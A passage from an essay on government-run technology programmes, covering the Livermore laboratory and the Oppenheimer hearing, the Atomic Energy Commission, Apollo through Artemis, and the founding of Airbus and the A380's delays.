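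Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, refused to put Teller in charge of building the first full test device. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) calls this decision entirely justified. Teller left and campaigned for a second laboratory, arguing that Los Alamos was too slow and needed a rival. The Air Force and Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, agreed. Oppenheimer and the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, thought that Los Alamos was making good progress and that a rival would compete with it for scarce scientists.

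The commission's advisers controlled much of what its members heard about the dispute. When the advisers discussed a second laboratory in December 1951, Oppenheimer left the discussion out of his summary, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*. The laboratory's supporters bypassed the advisers. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) credits David Griggs, an Air Force scientist, with getting Teller a meeting with the secretary of defense in March 1952.

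Lawrence also made the proposal cheap to carry out. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, explains that Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley already had a site in Livermore, California, where it was helping to build a giant particle accelerator. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the commission gave up on it in August 1952. But the site was ready, and young Berkeley physicists had used it to prepare measurements for a 1951 bomb test, which went very well. Both Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that having this team available helped change their minds. The new laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a planned budget of $600,000. The government could set up a competing laboratory quickly because Lawrence's laboratory had remained a separate organisation throughout the Manhattan Project.

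### Failures, then small warheads

Livermore's first two devices, tested in the spring of 1953, each exploded with the force of about 200 tons of TNT, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025). Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) quotes Bradbury as asking, "Where are the new ideas?" A year later, the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test produced about 110 kilotons, though its designers had hoped for roughly 1,000. Livermore's first success came in March 1955.

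The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) treats the early failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. This is a generous reading, since Hacker thinks the designers were inexperienced and often reworked ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. More important, the failures did not threaten the laboratory. By 1954 it had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's. A new company with three failed products and no sales might not have lasted that long.

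In 1956 Teller told a Navy conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. Bartman (2023) writes in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* that it would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. Livermore took part eagerly in the follow-up study, while Los Alamos sent only token representation, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. The commission gave Livermore the job in August 1957, and the Navy deployed the warhead on its Polaris missiles in 1960. Engineers later found that a safety device in many of these warheads could jam and prevent a proper explosion, so the warhead needed a redesign.

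Polaris is the best evidence that the commission needed a second laboratory. Competition between the two laboratories is unlikely to have produced the hydrogen bomb sooner, though some supporters say it did, and Washington Monthly reports this as historians' view. When Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, Livermore had been open for two months and the crucial idea was more than a year and a half old. Los Alamos may have worked faster because it feared a rival, but Livermore itself could not have contributed much in that time.

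The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, according to the National Academies. They also checked each other's work. In the 1980s, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser Livermore was developing, which would have been powered by a nuclear explosion, was not feasible. Outside physicists could have raised general doubts, but few people without a clearance could have examined the design in detail. The laboratories' reviews could also be wrong. Washington Monthly describes a Livermore review that advised against building the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, because of safety concerns that turned out to be mistaken.

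### Did the rivalry produce weapons nobody needed?

The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Critics blame the laboratories for part of this growth, since each had staff to keep busy and designs to promote. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later argued in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that the enthusiasm of weapons scientists had helped lead the country to build far more than its security required.

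Sybil Francis's 1995 thesis, *Warhead politics*, gives a more complicated explanation. What the laboratories built depended on demand from the armed forces, support in Congress for competition, and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The rule probably reduced the waste of two teams designing the same warhead, but it also gave Livermore a reason to propose weapons that no military service had asked for yet. The Army, Navy and Air Force were also competing with each other for nuclear roles, so even a single laboratory would have faced heavy demand. The rivalry between the laboratories therefore probably explains the variety of the weapons more than their number.

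Some critics think the case for two laboratories ended with the Cold War. In 1996 the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, called Livermore's weapons work "essentially redundant" and claimed that the laboratories' reviews of each other mostly protected their funding. The dispute over the W88 is evidence against that claim, but competition inside a monopoly does have a weakness, because both laboratories depended on the same customer and gained when its budget rose. In June 1957 Lawrence and Teller met Eisenhower and urged him not to stop nuclear tests, which both laboratories needed.

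### The Oppenheimer hearing

Teller's disagreement with Los Alamos led to a new laboratory, but Oppenheimer lost his government work because of his disagreement with the supporters of the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954.

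Oppenheimer had close ties to communists before the war, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. Both were serious, but the commission had known about them when it cleared him in 1947. The new element in the charges was his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more", as Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* quotes him.

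The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners then voted four to one against him, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. In their written decision, they cited his character and associations and denied that his advice was the reason. That denial is hard to accept given how Strauss handled the case. He had asked the FBI to wiretap Oppenheimer, which the public learned only in 1975, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

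A clearance mattered so much because the commission controlled the whole field. A chemist fired by DuPont could work for another company, but nobody outside the commission's system could lawfully give Oppenheimer the secret information he needed to advise on weapons. Teller had dissented at least as much in 1951, but he did better, largely because he had allies in the Air Force and Congress.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

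Two months after the decision on Oppenheimer, Congress rewrote the atomic law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence from the commission, although the government still owned the fuel until Congress changed that rule in 1964. The commission now had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether the reactors were safe. In 1946 it had few private firms to regulate, although EBSCO's reference article traces this double task to the agency's founding.

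The Joint Committee should have been a check on the commission. It had unusual powers. It could send bills to both the House and the Senate, and the law required the commission to keep it fully informed. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had taken over much of the executive's role in making policy. It used its position to demand more reactors and faster construction. Two of its members, Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, thought industry was moving too slowly, and in 1956 they sponsored a bill for the government to build power reactors itself. The bill failed in the House.

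That year the commission's safety advisers doubted that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The commission allowed construction anyway and did not release the advisers' report. Murray told Congress about the report, and the Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, protested strongly. In 1957 Congress required the advisers' reports on reactor licences to be made public. The committee could therefore oversee the commission effectively, at least when a commissioner broke with his colleagues.

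The Atomic Energy Commission was more protective of the industry as a whole. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, most of it public money. A mid-1960s update pointed to even worse consequences, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973. An agency that only regulated reactors would have had less reason to hide such a result.

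This was an odd case of political capture, because the committee's leading members needed little persuading. They wanted the same thing as the commission and the reactor makers, and most of the people best able to contradict them worked for the commission.

### Did state backing choose the wrong reactor?

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design won because it got an early start rather than because it was best. The US Navy chose it for submarines, where a compact reactor was especially useful. The commission then adapted a naval design for the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. General Electric and Westinghouse gained experience with light water and sold early plants at a loss to win the market.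 Builders learned from each new plant how to make the next one cheaper, while competing designs had fewer chances to improve. Economists use the term lock-in when an early lead keeps a technology ahead, even if a rival could have become better with the same investment.

Nuclear Engineering International supports Cowan's account and points out that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years. But this also creates a difficulty for him, because gas-cooled reactors had state backing and an early start too. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, stressed that light water won despite a 15-year effort by Britain and France to make gas and graphite the basis of the world's nuclear power. Cowan's argument survives because American spending and orders were much larger, but early state support alone cannot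 explain the result.

It is also doubtful that the losing designs were better. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors, and Dungeness B took 18 years from being ordered to producing its first power. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that claims of harmful lock-in need evidence of a better alternative that people could have adopted at the time. For reactors that evidence is thin, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers.

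In 1954 the commission began a five-year programme to test five kinds of reactor, so the monopoly did explore alternatives in research. But the Navy's urgent order had already put one of them, light water, ahead. Cowan is more convincing about how light water got its lead than about what the world lost as a result.

### The critics and the break-up

By the late 1960s the commission was licensing much larger reactors, and some of the most damaging criticism came from scientists it paid. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Livermore laboratory argued that the permitted radiation limits could cause thousands of extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received the full dose. Other experts thought their estimates were far too high. The laboratory soon took away most of Tamplin's staff, which made the commission look unwilling to hear criticism, whether or not the estimates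 were right.

A second dispute concerned the emergency system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The commission issued interim rules and kept licensing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by academics in Massachusetts, challenged the rules at hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year. Researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they had doubts too. The tests showed that the commission was more confident than its evidence allowed, although they did not prove that the system would fail, because the small model was a poor copy of a real reactor.

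Courts were harder for the commission to influence. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to take environmental effects seriously when it licensed reactors. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling and told the industry that the commission's job was to protect the public interest, not to solve the industry's problems.

Congress finally separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975. The weapons laboratories and the promotion of nuclear power went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress acted partly in response to safety critics and partly because the oil crisis of 1973 had made it and the White House want one agency for all kinds of energy research.

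The split did not immediately change how regulators behaved, partly because most of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The Joint Committee lasted a little longer than the agency it had championed. Several of its most powerful members had retired by the end of 1976, and other committees wanted a say in nuclear policy. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation, and Congress abolished it later that year. Several committees divided up its work, and the members of some were much less keen on nuclear power.

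## Apollo, 1961 to 1972, and the space programme it left behind

The Apollo programme landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. President Kennedy proposed to Congress in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, that the country attempt a landing before the end of the decade. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1958, ran the programme in public and hired private companies to do most of the work.

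### One agency and thousands of contractors

NASA brought together mostly existing parts of the government. It took over the laboratories of an older aeronautics agency and then the Army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, led by Wernher von Braun. It merged no companies, and the Air Force kept its own space programme.

NASA's engineers chose the overall design and divided the hardware among prime contractors. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. North American also built the command module, in which three astronauts travelled to the Moon and back, and Grumman built the lander. North American and Douglas each merged with another company in 1967, but NASA did not arrange either merger.

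*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), an economic study of the space race, reports that NASA had 34,300 staff of its own in 1965, and that its contractors' staff had grown from 30,500 to 376,700 in the previous five years. NASA usually says that more than 20,000 companies and universities took part. Its first administrator, Keith Glennan, preferred contractors because he disliked adding to the government payroll and wanted to strengthen the aerospace industry. NASA could still judge the contractors' work because many of its engineers had built rockets or spacecraft themselves.

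The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Rockets took $9.4 billion and spacecraft $8.1 billion. Other modern equivalents are much lower. The Space Review puts Apollo at about $100 billion in 2010 dollars, which would be roughly $150 billion in 2025 after ordinary inflation. The gap is mostly because the Planetary Society uses a price index for aerospace projects. NASA itself had trouble agreeing on the total. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found notes in its archive from a meeting that made no progress on the question because the data were "extremely sketchy".

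NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at 4.4% in 1966, and about half of that went to Apollo. Apollo stayed much closer to its early estimate than the Manhattan Project had, mainly because James Webb, Glennan's successor, had told the White House to expect about $20 billion, well above his engineers' figures. Congress also funded the programme early, so spending peaked three years before the first landing, when the hardest development work was under way. The Planetary Society notes that few NASA programmes since have had the money they needed when they needed it.

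### How an unpopular idea won

In 1961 most people at NASA expected to reach the Moon in one of two ways. A gigantic rocket could send one spacecraft straight to the surface and back, or several smaller rockets could carry up parts for astronauts to assemble in Earth orbit. Either way, the craft that landed would be heavy, because it had to carry the fuel and heat shield for the journey home.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main spacecraft would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and brought them back. The lander needed no heat shield and much less fuel, so a single Saturn V could launch everything. If the two craft failed to meet again, the astronauts in the lander would have no hope of rescue. Nobody had yet docked two spacecraft, and several NASA committees dismissed the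 idea.

In November 1961 Houbolt wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, skipping several levels of management. Seamans passed the letter to the office in charge of human spaceflight, which compared the options in detail. The engineers in Houston who would have to design the spacecraft were persuaded first, largely because a separate lander was much simpler. In June 1962 von Braun agreed too, surprising his staff in Huntsville, who had worked for months on assembly in Earth orbit. George Low, who later ran the Apollo spacecraft office, thought NASA might not have made this choice without Houbolt's letter.

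Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, still objected, and argued with Webb and von Braun in front of the president that September. Kennedy let Webb decide. Wiesner lost, but his objection did some good because it made NASA defend its choice to someone outside the agency with his own technical advisers. Few people could have made the Manhattan Project defend its choices in this way.

The episode is good evidence that a centralised project can change its plans. But it was an easy case, because Houbolt needed only calculations to keep arguing for his idea. A dissenter who needed a factory or a test rocket would have had to persuade the managers who controlled the budget before he could show that he was right.

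The Soviet programme is a rough comparison. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes how rival design bureaus fought over missions and money. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, refused to build the engines that Sergei Korolev wanted for his Moon rocket, so Korolev turned to a less experienced supplier and used thirty smaller engines in the first stage. All four launches of the rocket failed. A stronger central authority might have settled the quarrel, but the Soviet government also spent less than the United States and did not approve a landing until 1964. American secrecy had little to do with the result. Soviet engineers could read about Apollo and also planned to use lunar-orbit rendezvous, but they could not copy the industry that built it.

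### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a command module on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and killed all three. The hatch opened inward, so the rising cabin pressure held it shut.

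NASA had known about problems at North American for more than a year. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, took a team to review the company's work on the command module and the rocket's second stage. They found late deliveries, overspending and poor workmanship on both. NASA pressed North American to improve but did not tell Congress about the review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing after the fire, NASA officials at first denied that any such report existed, and Webb seems not to have known about it.

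The review had not predicted a fire, though, and a Senate committee later concluded that the problems Phillips described had not caused the accident. NASA was responsible for some of the most dangerous features. North American had proposed a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the cabin, but NASA preferred pure oxygen, which was simpler and lighter and had worked on earlier spacecraft. In 1966 an executive at General Electric, which was checking Apollo's reliability for NASA, warned the spacecraft manager about the risk of fire.

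NASA persuaded President Johnson to let it run the inquiry, and its own employees held most of the seats on the board. The board still severely criticised the command module's design, wiring and quality control, and the large amount of flammable material in the cabin. Because the rocket held no fuel, nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, so no rescue team was ready for a cabin fire. The board's evidence also showed the effect of the schedule. The module had arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered 623 more afterwards.

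In 1961 NASA's evaluators ranked the Martin Company's bid for the command module first, but the agency's leaders chose North American for its experience with piloted aircraft. By 1967 NASA could not easily punish North American by switching contractors, because a new one could hardly have produced a safe module before 1970. NASA kept the company but moved its own spacecraft manager to another job, and North American replaced the head of its space division. Engineers removed most of the flammable material, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad and designed a hatch that opened outward within seconds. Congress set up an independent safety panel. The next crew flew in October 1968, after a delay of about 21 months.

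A second command module design might have given NASA an alternative, but not necessarily a safer one, because the agency would probably have specified pure oxygen for both. Outside scrutiny helped more. Because NASA worked in public, the board's findings came out within ten weeks, and a senator could expose the review NASA had kept to itself. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission hid an alarming study of reactor accidents for years.

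### Did the space race make the economy grow?

People often justify Apollo by its spin-offs. The spacecraft's guidance computer is a better example than the popular ones, Teflon, Velcro and the orange drink Tang, which all existed before Kennedy's speech. In the early 1960s the computer used a large share of the integrated circuits made in the United States, which helped manufacturers improve the chips and cut prices. But the Air Force was also buying them for missiles, so the industry might have developed almost as quickly without Apollo.

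Estimates of the total benefit have often assumed what they were meant to measure. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute calculated for NASA that each dollar spent on space research would return about seven dollars, but it assumed that this research paid off as well as American research in general.

Kantor and Whalley tried to measure the space programme's effect on manufacturing. NASA looked for firms that were already good at the relevant technology, and those firms might have grown anyway, so they could not simply compare places that won contracts with places that did not. Instead, they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in them. An electronics industry with many such patents, for example, was likely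 to get NASA money for reasons unrelated to how its county was doing in the 1960s. The researchers compared the growth of these specialised industries with that of other industries and counties from 1947 to 1992.

The favoured industries had not been growing unusually fast before the space race, which supports the method. The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) reports that these industries afterwards grew by 35% to 50% more than the others in jobs, output and capital. However, they did not become much more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The effects were no larger in the 1980s than in the 1960s, so slow adoption of new technology does not explain the result.

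Kantor and Whalley compared NASA's contracts with other public spending by calculating a multiplier, the extra output that results from each extra dollar. Their 2023 draft gave 1.6, close to a typical estimate of 1.8 for other government spending, but the published study, *Moonshot* (2025), gave only about 0.3. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely heavily on either number. But Kantor and Whalley found no sign of local technological spillovers in either version, and *Moonshot* called the programme's economic effects "only modest".

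The study could still have missed some benefits because it left out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing. Comparing places also cannot easily reveal a benefit that reached the whole country at once, such as cheaper chips. Even so, the study is the best available evidence that heavy spending on one engineering goal does not automatically make the rest of the economy more inventive. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly sped up existing ideas. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission.

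### From Apollo to the Shuttle

NASA's contracts reached many states, although California got by far the largest share. NASA chose the sites of its centres partly for political reasons. Houston won the centre for human spaceflight in 1961, when its congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. Today NASA has nine centres in eight states, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

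This support was too weak to keep Apollo going. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.9% in 1970, and the agency cancelled the last three planned landings. Most of the contractors' jobs disappeared. The big Apollo centres in Texas, Alabama and Florida survived and needed a new project. In 1970 NASA instead closed its electronics research centre in Massachusetts, whose work probably had more uses outside the space programme than most of what NASA did.

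The new project was the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft that President Nixon approved in January 1972. John Logsdon's *After Apollo?* (2015) shows that he did so partly for the aerospace jobs in California and other states he wanted to win that year. NASA also needed the Air Force's support, so it gave the Shuttle a larger cargo bay and wings suited to military missions. NASA promised dozens of cheap flights a year but never flew more than nine in a year. According to The Space Review, the Shuttle cost about $200 billion in 2010 dollars over 40 years, twice as much as Apollo.

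The Shuttle also led to a consolidation that Apollo had avoided. The government planned to launch almost all its satellites on the Shuttle and let production of older rockets run down. The Air Force objected, and in 1985 it won permission to buy ten conventional rockets as backups. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned that cold weather might cause the boosters' seals to fail, but managers at the company and NASA went ahead with the launch. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months, and many satellites had to wait. The military then went back to buying conventional rockets in quantity.

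### The law that required a rocket

In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling NASA's plans for new rockets to replace the Shuttle and relying more on private companies to carry astronauts. Congress instead passed a law requiring NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The law set a minimum lifting capacity, aimed for a first flight by the end of 2016, and told NASA to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle parts where practical. Most of the money therefore went to familiar contractors and centres, including Boeing, which built the main stage, and the Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the work.

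The law had a technical justification, because reusing proven engines reduced risk and engineers with rare skills might otherwise have left. But it also protected suppliers from competition that might have shown whether a different rocket was better. The SLS first flew in November 2022, almost six years late. By 2024 NASA had spent about $24 billion on it, according to Payload.

The cost of an SLS launch is often quoted wrongly. New Space Economy compares an original expectation of about $500 million with the $4.1 billion that NASA's inspector general calculated in 2022, but the larger figure also covers the Orion capsule and the launch site. The rocket alone came to about $2.2 billion, which is still more than four times the original figure. The White House made the same mistake in its 2026 budget request, which gave $4 billion as the cost of the SLS alone, as quoted in Universe Today's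 *The White House Releases its 2026 Budget Request for NASA*.

The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have ended the SLS and Orion after one more landing mission. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows SLS funding falling from $2.6 billion in 2024 to nothing by 2029. According to Fortune (2026), supporters lobbied Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brian Babin, two Texas Republicans who represented many of the workers whose jobs were at stake. By July 2025 Cruz was leading a push that restored about $6.7 billion, although his party backed most of the president's other priorities. The resulting law required two further flights, according to *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else*.

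This is strong evidence of political capture, because legislators with jobs at stake twice overrode a president who wanted to change course. But capture is only part of the explanation. No commercial rocket was ready to replace the SLS for sending astronauts to the Moon, and many members of Congress wanted to get there before China.

### Artemis in 2026

The SLS carries crews for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In April 2026 Artemis II took four people around the Moon without landing. Two months earlier, NASA had announced it would keep the existing rocket and drop an upgraded version, partly to launch more often. It later paused a planned space station in lunar orbit.

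*NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2026) examined four systems that these decisions affected. Their combined contract value had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion.

| System | Contractor | Early contract value | Value when work stopped | First delivery date | Projected delivery if work had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
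| More powerful upper stage | Boeing | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter between stage and capsule | Dynetics | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Second launch tower | Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| Living quarters for the lunar station | Northrop Grumman | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

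Congress had ordered the upper stage in 2015. Bechtel underestimated the work on the tower, and its cost-plus contract left NASA to pay for the mistake. But NASA had ordered the tower, which was mainly for the upper stage, before anyone had settled that stage's design. NASA also had trouble with a fixed-price contract for the living quarters, which it found hard to manage for a product still in development, and it switched to cost-plus in 2024. Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026) reports that NASA has since removed $1.6 billion of work on the tower from its assets.

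Artemis is still cheaper than Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that Artemis will cost about $105 billion up to its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo in the same dollars. However, his Artemis figure only counts spending from 2017, so it leaves out the first years of work on the SLS and Orion.

NASA has hired two companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, to build competing lunar landers. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review by Congress's auditors, found that important lander demonstrations were already more than a year behind schedule. For 2027 the White House asked for $1.495 billion for the SLS rocket on top of $1.025 billion from the 2025 law, which would bring spending close to its 2024 level. The White House still wants commercial replacements for the SLS but has dropped the deadline for retiring it.

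The next flight, Artemis III, will now stay in Earth orbit and test docking with the landers. NASA hopes to land astronauts on Artemis IV in 2028. Workers finished stacking the boosters for Artemis III at the end of September 2026, according to APR's *Alabama built moon rocket gets kudos from NASA* (2026). In late October, NASA still had no launch date more exact than 2027 and no full cost estimate for the mission. GAO first asked for the estimate in December 2019, according to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

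## Airbus, 1967 to 2026

When Apollo began, NASA's contractors were already among the largest aircraft makers in the world, while European firms were much smaller. In 1970 Boeing had 60% of the market for commercial aircraft and Douglas had 26%, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a study by American Compass, a group that favours industrial policy. Britain and France had designed good jets, such as the Trident and the Caravelle, but sold too few to match American costs.

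The average cost of an aircraft falls as a manufacturer builds more of the same type, for two reasons. The manufacturer spends heavily on design and tooling before it delivers the first aircraft, and has to spread that cost over later sales. Workers also get faster with practice, so the hundredth aircraft of a type takes much less labour than the tenth. A firm that sells mainly to one medium-sized country gains little from either effect.

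### How the partnership worked

British, French and West German officials began studying a joint wide-body airliner in 1965. In 1967 their governments agreed to pay all its development costs, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain left in 1969 because its government doubted that the aircraft, the A300, would sell and had more hope for an engine Rolls-Royce was developing for the American firm Lockheed. Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the wing, stayed as a subcontractor and paid for its work with its own money and some from the West German government.

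The French and German partners founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970, under a French legal form that lets companies run a joint business without merging. Airbus Industrie coordinated the design, sold the aircraft and looked after customers, while the national firms kept their factories and built the parts. Spain's CASA joined in 1971. British Aerospace, a state-owned company that had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, joined in 1979. Boeing had also wanted it as a partner.

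| Country | Partner | Ownership from 1979 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Aérospatiale | 37.9% | Cockpit, centre section, final assembly in Toulouse |
| West Germany | Deutsche Airbus | 37.9% | Most of the fuselage |
| Britain | British Aerospace | 20% | Wings |
| Spain | CASA | 4.2% | Horizontal tail |

A work share is the part of the job that goes to each country's industry. The shares roughly followed ownership and government money, and partners usually kept the same parts from one model to the next. They became very good at making those parts, but work was hard to move to a cheaper site. The partners also supplied the business they owned, so each had a reason to charge a high price for its sections and hide its real costs from the others. Airbus Industrie did not have to publish accounts that would have exposed this.

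Launch aid is a government loan for developing an aircraft. The maker repays it through a levy on each aircraft sold. For example, a government might lend €1 billion against expected sales of 500 aircraft and collect €2 million, plus interest, on each. If the maker sells only 250, the government loses about half its money. If it sells more than 500, the government may go on collecting a royalty. Launch aid therefore also insures the maker against poor sales, and a bank would charge a lot for that insurance. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost.

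The German government also promised to cover some of Deutsche Airbus's losses if the dollar fell, since the firm sold in dollars and paid its workers in marks. The economist Gernot Klepper treats these guarantees, along with support for market entry, as central to the Airbus case. Germany dropped the guarantees after a trade panel ruled against them in 1992.

Works in Progress credits Airbus's success mostly to its attention to customers. Airbus engineers shrank the A300 to about 250 seats when airlines found the first design too big, and they chose American engines that airlines already trusted. But Airbus still sold hardly any aircraft in 1976. It recovered after Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, borrowed four for six months and then bought 23. A private newcomer would probably not have survived the slump, so state money also mattered. State money and partnership were not enough on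 their own, however. Britain and France had both for Concorde, a supersonic airliner that few airlines wanted, and only 14 Concordes entered service.

### The A380 and its wiring

By the late 1990s the partners wanted to build a double-deck airliner, the A380, at a cost of more than €10 billion. They also faced a larger Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS in 2000. The next year EADS and the British partner, by then called BAE Systems, put their Airbus factories into a single company, of which EADS owned 80%. BAE sold its share in 2006.

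The single company inherited the old sites and their ways of working. Engineers in Hamburg and Spain used version 4 of the design program CATIA, while those in France and Britain had moved to version 5. The two versions stored shapes differently, so details could go missing when files moved between them, and a change made at one site did not always reach the others.

The A380 had about 530 kilometres of wiring. Workers in Hamburg installed bundles of it in the fuselage sections, then sent the sections to Toulouse. When workers there tried to join them, many wires were too short for their route through the real structure. Hundreds of German workers went to Toulouse to help rewire the first aircraft by hand.

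Airbus announced a six-month delay to the A380 in 2005, another six-month delay in June 2006 and a further one-year delay in October 2006. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, almost two years late. EADS estimated that the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. The chief executive of Airbus and one of the two heads of EADS resigned.

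Work sharing was partly responsible for the A380's delay. Hamburg had its part of the work largely because Germany expected a share comparable to France's, and each site had kept the software of its national predecessor. But the same countries had divided up the A320 and A330 without a failure on this scale. Christian Streiff, who took over Airbus that summer, blamed the late introduction of the three-dimensional computer model and staff still learning to use it. A single owner could have required a common program in 2001 but did not. Boeing gave all its 787 suppliers the same program and avoided the software problem, but the plane was more than three years late, mainly because Boeing had outsourced so much of the work. The A380's delay is therefore better evidence of the risks of badly coordinated sites than of multinational ownership. It also shows that a legal merger does not by itself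 make teams use the same tools.

Airbus delivered 251 A380s before production ended in 2021, far too few to repay the launch aid in full. When it announced in 2019 that it would end the programme, it had repaid about a third of the €942 million it had borrowed from Germany.

### Who gained and who paid

Economists have tried to judge whether the subsidies were worthwhile by comparing the actual market with a simulated one without Airbus. Baldwin and Krugman did this for the A300 and Boeing's competing 767 in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988). They chose values for costs, demand and learning so that their model roughly reproduced real sales, then removed Airbus and let Boeing supply the market alone. In the model, airlines gained from Airbus's entry because competition lowered prices. The United States lost overall because Boeing's lost profits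 exceeded what American airlines and passengers saved. The benefit to Europe of cheaper aircraft roughly equalled the cost of the subsidy, and whether Europe gained overall depended on assumptions such as the interest rate.

Damien Neven and Paul Seabright used a similar method in *European industrial policy* (1995) but covered more of Airbus's range and gave more weight to McDonnell Douglas. They thought Europe would probably earn a positive return, mostly by taking profits from the American makers. Buyers gained less than in Baldwin and Krugman's model, because two American firms would have kept competing even without Airbus. That assumption is more realistic for the 1980s, although nobody knows how long McDonnell Douglas would have stayed in the market.

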